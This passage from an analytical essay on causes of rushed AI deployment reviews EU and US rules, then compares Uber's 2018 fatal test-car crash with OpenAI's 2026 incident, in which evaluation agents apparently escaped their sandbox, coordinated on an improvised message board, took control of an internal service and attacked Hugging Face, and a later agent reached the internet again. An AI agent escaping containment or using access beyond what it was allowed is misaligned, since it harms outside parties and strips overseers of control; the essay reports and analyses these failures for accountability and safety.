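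The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over carelessness, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the year's incidents, some of which happened during testing, before there was a product that could be defective. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing it back, and one Green member said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

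### American guidance and state laws

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does most of the technical work on AI standards. It is a federal agency that writes guidance but cannot compel companies to follow it. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the initiative covers how agents identify themselves, stay secure and work with other software.

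In October, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It advises them to give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and expect it to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. If companies recorded near-misses in the same way, they would have some of the shared evidence about agents that is now missing.

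Under the same practices, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and proceed only when its leadership is satisfied. This makes leadership responsible for the decision, but overconfident leaders are easily satisfied. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does include a step for coordinating with affected parties, but leaves it to the company whose agent caused the harm.

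The second result is a list of ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: an agent should have its own identity, access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter, and people should step in when the stakes rise. The access token at PocketOS, which gave an agent control of a whole account, broke nearly all of these principles. NIST concedes that current technology and standards do not fully meet every one of them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its core guidance on incident response, which organisations use for all kinds of software, to cover AI systems.

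At the White House in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on voluntary safety measures. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, so it adds an auditor but doesn't set a standard for the audit.

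States have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. This makes a company's own promises binding, but the company still chooses what to promise and may loosen a promise later if it publishes a reason. Anthropic loosened a promise in much the same way when it dropped its pledge to pause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

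| Rule | Force in December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | How developers assess, limit and report risks |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Not yet in application | The system's design and its maker's procedures, in listed uses only |
| AI Act: ban on intimate imagery | Binding since 2 December | What a system produces |
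| Product Liability Directive | Due to apply from 9 December | Who pays individuals after harm |
| NIST's practices and principles | Voluntary | The access and limits that companies give agents |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls and audits |
| California's law | Binding | What developers publish and report |
| New York's law | Binding from January 2027 | What developers publish and report |

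The guidance that most directly addresses how an agent behaves is voluntary, while most of the binding rules concern the developer's paperwork or compensation after an accident. Nothing in the table limits how often an agent may exceed its instructions.

### The case for relying on general law

The law has always applied to AI agents. A software company, like any other, can be sued for negligence if its carelessness harms people, and breaking into a computer is a crime. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has made this point, citing both civil and criminal liability. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents and says companies have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models, even during testing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating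 AI companies.

Liability has an advantage over a standard because the regulator doesn't have to know which test to require. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes can work that out for itself, and it knows its product better than anyone else. In the first invented example, a company that bore the whole loss would have waited for the month of testing even if no rule required it.

Courts can also hold a company liable when its industry has no standards. In 1928 two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, but few tugs at the time carried one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer that skipped a test could not safely defend itself by showing that its rivals had skipped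 it too.

By December 2026 the investigations had produced only a subpoena in California, an open inquiry in Washington and a set of questions from Brussels, all after accidents had happened. The threat of investigation may still have influenced OpenAI, which paused some of its training when it could already expect lawyers and officials to take an interest, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it mattered.

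General law also fits agents badly. The main American computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and it is hard to identify a person who intended OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face. Vendors' contracts often exclude liability for business customers' losses. A small developer cannot pay for a $20 billion accident, so it has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns. Courts are also slow. Hand's judgment came four years after the storm, while a developer may now release several models in a year.

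Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight on a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety. The decree also lets courts presume that an AI system caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. But the crime covers only measures that another rule makes mandatory. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so prosecutors may have little to enforce before then.

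### Standards that come too early

Some critics think a bad standard would be worse than none. A company that has passed an official test can stop looking for faults. A rule written around chatbots might have required developers to check what a model says but not what it can do with an access token.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives reasons to doubt any standard that only requires tests before release. Some dangerous abilities appear only in use, or after another company has adapted the model and given it tools. An agent that keeps learning may also come to differ greatly from the version that passed the tests. The think tank concludes that governments should regulate earlier and define which systems nobody should build. That goes much further than most proposals for standards, but the objection to relying on a single test before release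 is sound.

Another worry is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a required set of tests costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. Large companies might welcome such a rule because it keeps small ones out. Lawmakers can limit the damage with revenue thresholds. California's main duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds protect start-ups but leave their customers with less protection, even though a small vendor's agent can also delete a database.

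Both objections apply more strongly to detailed tests than to simple limits on what an agent can access. For example, a rule that a coding agent must not hold the only key to a customer's backups would rarely need revision and takes little effort to follow.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter asking for limits of this kind. CNA reports that about 400 people signed it, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463. The signatories come from 34 countries and include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field.

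The signatories want organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately, starting by air-gapping the models (cutting them off from outside networks). An international body would then standardise safer ways to give models internet access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make the failures public.

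With an air gap, a developer can show that testing is sufficient by proving that the model has no outside connection, without having to prove that it is safe. An inspector can check a connection far more easily than a failure rate. Fortune reports that OpenAI's models left their test environment in July through a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, a weakness that an air gap would have addressed.

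A standard alone would have been less likely to prevent Anthropic's failure. The company already had a rule against internet access in its cybersecurity tests but had no one to check that staff followed it. The proposed reporting duty might help over time, because companies that must publish such mistakes have more reason to look for them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. He may be right, but that hardly counts against the letter, since good containment depends on good engineering. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Her officials have the power to demand answers, but the law contains no technical standard for containing an agent.

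The proposal would limit products that need the internet. An air-gapped browser agent is useless, and a coding agent without a connection can do much less. Governments would also have to agree on the new body, and the adviser writing in the Observer expects that to take a long time. He suggests that large banks, hospitals and retailers write common requirements into their contracts in the meantime. Private certificates such as AIUC-1 could serve as a starting point, but neither the contracts nor the certificates would bind a developer that sells only to other customers.

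Independent testers also depend on governments not to block their access to models. Two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

### What the industry has asked for

If companies had created the gap in standards themselves, it would be more a result of competition than a separate cause of early release. There is good evidence that some companies have lobbied against binding rules. In 2023 TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety precautions and outside audits for the largest models. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz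 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

The engineering company Siemens was among the main supporters of removing machinery products from the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers agreed to this in the summer of 2026 and it is now law, according to Antena 3's *Scandal la Comisia Europeană*. The chair of Siemens's supervisory board, Jim Hagemann Snabe, is also the European Commission's envoy for industrial AI. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reports that the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions, is investigating whether the Commission properly handled a possible conflict of interest. The inquiry concerns his appointment and has not found that he influenced the law.

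Other companies have asked for rules. Anthropic cautiously supported the final version of SB 1047 and endorsed the weaker law that California passed in 2025. In 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic competes as hard as its rivals, so competitive pressure does not always lead a company to oppose rules.

Lobbying also cannot explain the whole gap. Europe had a binding law and a formal request for standards, and the standards were still late. Industry experts usually play a large part in writing technical standards, so they might have slowed the work, but a new subject and a slow committee would be enough to explain two missed deadlines. Outsiders cannot easily find out which it was. In November the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on this point (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*,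 2026).

Governments have their own reasons not to regulate AI. President Trump rejects what he calls overly burdensome regulation and wants AI to spread quickly. An American president who sees AI as a contest with China might choose voluntary rules even if no company asked for them. Meanwhile, more than 20 state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large models urgently.

### Later is not the same as safer

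Rules have affected when some customers could use AI products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had said it lacked information. In spring 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, but not in most of Europe, where it said it was still working on access.

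The changes that followed the first two cases mainly concerned privacy. ChatGPT returned to Italy with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, but it made mistakes as often as before. A rule that isn't about safety can delay a product by months without anyone testing whether the product works safely. OpenAI did not say which rules, if any, had delayed its agent in Europe, and it may have needed the time for translation or legal advice.

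European customers may still have gained something from waiting. By the time a product reaches them, its developer has repaired some of the faults that American users ran into. This iterative deployment makes the product safer in Europe, but it doesn't make the first release any more careful. A rule can change the first release only if it applies where the developer launches first, or covers a market so large that the developer prefers to comply everywhere.

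The AI Act has not yet been a fair test of whether developers under a binding standard do safety work they used to skip, while others go on skipping it. Its duties for general-purpose models had applied for eleven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so having the law in place did not prevent a serious failure. But the Commission could not impose fines until the following month, no technical standard existed, and one of the two models involved was an unreleased research system, which rules for products on the market may not have covered.

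## How the causes act together: two investigated cases

The best evidence on how the four causes combine comes from investigations of individual accidents, because no law or market has yet provided a clean test of them. Safety researchers studied such combinations long before anyone sold AI agents, and two of their accounts help interpret that evidence.

### How organisations drift towards an accident

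In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictures an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three limits. Past one limit the organisation goes bankrupt, past another its staff have more work than they will accept, and past the third the work is unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both habits tend to bring the organisation closer to the safety limit, and usually nobody can see how close it is.

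Layers of safeguards can hide the movement. If a system has three safeguards and one stops working, the other two still prevent an accident, so people may not notice the loss or may decide they never needed the one that failed. The danger grows when each department relies on safeguards that another department runs. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had decided its design, loading and timetable, and none of them could easily see how those decisions combined.

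All four causes fit this picture. Competition brings bankruptcy closer, so managers cut costs harder. Overconfident people believe the safety limit is further away than it is. A standard could mark the limit, and culture affects whether someone who sees the work approaching it can stop. Rasmussen had little faith in safety campaigns, because the pressure returns when they end. He preferred to make the limit visible and teach people to recognise it, which for an AI developer would mean better tests and clear rules for stopping.

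In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how people come to misplace the limit. She studied the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a ring, which the design did not allow for. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage and judged it acceptable. When they found more damage later, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. In January 1986 a joint failed on a cold morning and seven astronauts died. Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to consider a warning sign normal when it does no harm.

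Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed their own rules and did not knowingly gamble, because they were overconfident that the launch was safe. Others find this too kind, because the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it, and their managers overruled them.

A harmless outcome is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a team knows that a warning sign leads to disaster either 1 time in 20 or 1 time in 1,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. If the sign then appears ten times without harm, the team should still put the chance of the higher rate at 38%, because even at that rate, ten appearances in a row would be harmless about 60% of the time.

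Both accounts are easy to apply in hindsight, since some series of small steps precedes almost any accident. An investigator has to establish that the organisation gave up a wider margin to show drift, and that people repeatedly saw the warning sign and got used to it to show normalisation.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash.

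According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as the car approached at 45 mph. At that speed a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road can stop it in about 30 metres. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

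The system detected the emergency about 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to leave hard braking to the operator when a crash was already unavoidable. Hard braking at that moment could not have prevented the collision, but it could have roughly halved the impact speed. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

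The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own system was driving, without fully replacing them. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection. Simulations Volvo ran afterwards suggested that its systems would have avoided the crash or made it far less severe.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had removed another safeguard by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). General Motors' driverless car company, Cruise, used two. Uber said the second operator had mainly recorded data. If so, Uber gave up a safeguard without recognizing it as one, because a second operator would probably have noticed the first watching her phone. This is the clearest evidence of drift in the case, since Uber had once used the safer arrangement.

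The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Uber's driverless car unit had contributed by assessing safety risks and supervising its operators poorly, and by doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed the unit's failings to its inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division of its own, no formal safety plan and too few people with a background in safety management. Two further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

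#### Did Uber know the danger?

Uber knew that its system was unfinished and would sometimes fail, which is why it employed operators to catch the software's mistakes. The NTSB calls the danger from the system's limitations "anticipated", so Uber had to some extent accepted it. But the NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that operators would become complacent. Uber was overconfident about how reliably they would catch those mistakes.

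Some Uber staff were less confident. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, emailed colleagues to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents and to ask for two operators in every car, as The Information reported that December. Uber therefore had a written objection about one of the safeguards that failed, though it had only five days to act on it.

The consequences of the crash for Uber are also evidence of overconfidence. The company stopped testing on public roads for nine months, settled with members of Herzberg's family and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The crash was not the only reason for the sale, since the unit was already losing a lot of money. Uber still bore a large part of the loss from the crash, and even a company that cared only about profit would have paid for a second operator if it had foreseen this.

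The case comes close to the definition of rushed deployment. The car was a test vehicle, but Uber had given it access to public roads, and soon after the crash the company did the safety work it had left out. It put two people back in each car and made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Some of this work took months of engineering, but a careful company could have kept the second operator all along.

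#### Rules, rivals and reputation

Nobody outside Uber had told the company what it had to prove before testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of American cars, had published several versions of a policy on automated vehicles, but NTSB found that the policy gave no means of evaluating a driving system. Some states had written their own requirements, but Arizona required very little. NTSB later recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in its reply, but the assessments stayed voluntary.

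The NTSB did not establish that competition contributed to the crash. It named no rival among the causes and did not examine why Uber wanted its cars ready by a particular date. The agency's job is to prevent future accidents, so the lack of a finding does not rule out competition as a factor.

The evidence for competition comes from other sources. In 2016 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told Business Insider that Uber's survival depended on driverless cars, because a rival that had them first could undercut its whole business. A week after the crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018. Its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the operator, while Waymo, a rival, had reported nearly 5,600 in California. The two companies tested on different roads and counted interventions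 differently, but Uber was clearly far behind. The documents show a tight schedule and a strong rival, but not that either was the reason Uber removed the second operator.

Uber also had a reputation for ignoring rules. In December 2016 it began testing in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. This is good evidence of disruption culture and shows how a company can choose a state with weaker rules. But the NTSB found that Uber neglected safety, which can happen through inexperience as easily as through a wish to break rules. No published document connects a wish to break rules to the braking or the operator.

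### Waymo, with the same market and the same gap

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's driverless car project. It tested in the same part of Arizona as Uber, hoped to win the same passengers and faced the same lack of federal rules. If competition and missing rules were enough to cause a rushed deployment, Waymo should have rushed too.

In 2013 Google let employees try a system that drove on motorways while they supervised it, and cameras recorded some of them using their phones, putting on make-up or sleeping. Google abandoned the feature and decided to build cars that would not need a person to take over. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, described these tests to reporters in October 2017, so the danger of operators becoming complacent was public knowledge at about the time Uber removed its second operator. Waymo also published a voluntary safety report that month, as NHTSA had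 asked companies to do. Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

Driverless cars have since become an ordinary service in several American and Chinese cities. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel. By the company's own estimate, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The cars still make mistakes, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled their software because some had driven past stopped school buses. Uber now sells rides in Waymo's cars in some cities.

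Waymo's record shows that competition and missing rules do not force every company to rush, but not that a more cautious culture made the difference. Waymo started years before Uber, had a rich parent company and was ahead in the race, and a company that is ahead has less pressure to rush. If their positions had been reversed, the two companies might have behaved differently.

Cruise was also trying to catch Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise did not tell regulators clearly about the dragging, and California suspended its permits. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California had stricter rules than Arizona, so missing standards explain less of this case than of the Tempe one.

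### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. During the test, the agents left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Warning signs had appeared within OpenAI more than six weeks earlier. The table is based on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

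| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | It has not described any response. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. |
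| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. Responders found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it. | It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | It did not notice. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker. | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. |
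| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity. | It stopped the evaluations and connected them with the intrusion. |

#### Who knew

The leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. The team that saw the board in May and the people who investigated the alert on 27 June had this knowledge, but it did not reach those deciding whether to restart the evaluations. OpenAI has not explained why it did not.

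OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. In this summary, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, which is franker than the "could have" in the technical report it published the same day.

The decision of 27 June looks most like normalisation of deviance. Staff saw agents doing something nobody had intended, there was no visible harm outside the company, and the evaluation continued. But OpenAI does not say whether the people on call had seen similar behaviour before and become used to it. If this was their first such alert, they may have misjudged it. An overworked team dealing with hundreds of false alarms might have made the same decision, which would fit Rasmussen's account better. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts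 its staff were handling.

On 5 July the responders treated the outage mainly as a security problem. They found and closed the weaknesses, and reported one to the company that made the software. But the weaknesses were only part of the danger. The agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and the next day, after the restart, they had found another.

#### Safeguards that were switched off

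Like Uber, OpenAI was running its system without some of the available protections. It had removed the safeguards that stop its products from carrying out cyberattacks, to find out what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that block attacks, but not to leave out monitoring, which can alert staff without preventing the model from trying.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying what this misbehaviour looked like. Still, OpenAI could have connected its existing monitors to the evaluations, and it chose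 to do so soon after the accident.

OpenAI relied instead on the isolation of the test environment, which it had tested beforehand. It says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Relying on the isolation may have been a reasonable mistake before May. After staff had seen agents on the internet without permission, the company as a whole had evidence that the isolation did not hold, but continued to rely on it. That meets the definition of overconfidence, even if no single person had all the evidence.

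#### Pressure to finish

Neither of the main published investigations discusses competition. The evidence comes from a New York Times article. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its opening paragraphs. Two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion because they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the Times, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures.

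This account is stronger than most from unnamed staff because the journalists saw messages. If it is accurate, some executives had heard the warning and put the schedule first, which is closer to accepting a risk than to overlooking one. They may also have thought the employees were wrong. The published opening mentions no rival, and a release date can come from promises to customers or investors as well as from a rival's plans.

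#### Who investigated

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company's offices and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information. Almost all the records they read began on 7 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. Their review is therefore valuable evidence of what the agents did, but it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's account of who knew what.

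Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh review might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their decisions about wording, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB does not have this difficulty because it can investigate without a company's invitation.

OpenAI's own investigators are in an even weaker position. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies that this was the reason. The three warn that their former colleagues have become more afraid to speak.

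### A failed shutdown in September

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some training and announced stricter controls. About a month after the announcement, on 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet again and sent another company's chatbot at least 20 questions, including "What is the capital of France?" The incident did little harm, but it tested the new controls.

The alert worked, and a member of staff acknowledged it within three minutes, whereas in July OpenAI had needed eleven days to notice that agents were on the internet. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and that someone took more than two hours to stop it by hand. In August OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within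 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It is unclear whether this alert counted as one of the most severe, but if it did, OpenAI missed its own deadline by at least an hour and a half.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a written argument for why the training run was safe. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company as saying that this argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring to detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it but did not stop it. Two months after the first escape, OpenAI still trusted the isolation of its tests too much.

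Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after July were insufficient. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI rushed them because of a rival. Engineers can need more than a month to find every gap in a large system, and the company may have believed in good faith that it had closed them.

### Would a release review have caught it?

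The July intrusion began during an evaluation, not a product release. According to OpenAI (2026), the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never intended to sell. OpenAI ran the evaluation to find out which safeguards its models needed, so the evaluation was itself safety work. One can therefore object that the intrusion has nothing to do with early release. A release review would not have caught it, and a company that tested its products for an extra year would have run more such evaluations.

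The objection is right about release reviews. It counts against any remedy that begins only when a product is ready to ship.

The four causes may still have been present. OpenAI twice made a decision similar to a launch, when it let the evaluation continue on 27 June and when it restarted its evaluations on 7 July. By then agents had reached the internet, so running them again risked giving them real access. A reviewer with the whole history could have asked for monitoring before the restart. OpenAI now seems to accept that such a review is needed, since it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve a restart.

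OpenAI probably rushed the restart. It had just found that its agents had taken control of an internal service. It quickly closed the known weaknesses, within two days, but did not find out why the agents had behaved that way. A careful company would probably have taken longer and switched on the monitors it already had. The people who approved the restart can reply that the problem looked like a software flaw with a known repair, and that nobody had told them what had happened in May.

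### The four causes in the two cases

In the table, "found by investigators" means that the NTSB, or OpenAI in its own account, reached the conclusion. OpenAI had little reason to invent findings that embarrass it, but it chose what to look into. "Inferred by others" means that journalists, former staff or outside experts drew the connection from documents, testimony or disclosed incidents. "Unsupported" means that the connection rests on reputation or timing alone.

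| Cause | Uber's crash, 2018 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | **Inferred by others.** Internal documents show a tight schedule and a rival far ahead. | **Inferred by others.** Executives reportedly wanted tests to finish in time for a release, though no rival is named. |
| Overconfidence | **Found by investigators.** Uber did not adequately recognise that operators would stop paying attention. | **Found by investigators.** OpenAI concedes that it should have acted on earlier signals and that its September safety case rested on a false assumption. |
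| Culture of disruption | **Unsupported.** NTSB found an inadequate safety culture, which is a different thing from admiring disruption. | **Inferred by others.** Robinson blames a fast-moving culture. OpenAI found only that it escalated warnings poorly. |
| Missing standards | **Found by investigators.** Arizona's weak oversight contributed, and federal guidance offered no way to evaluate the system. | **Inferred by others.** Scientists have asked for binding rules on containment, but neither investigation examined whether such rules would have helped. |
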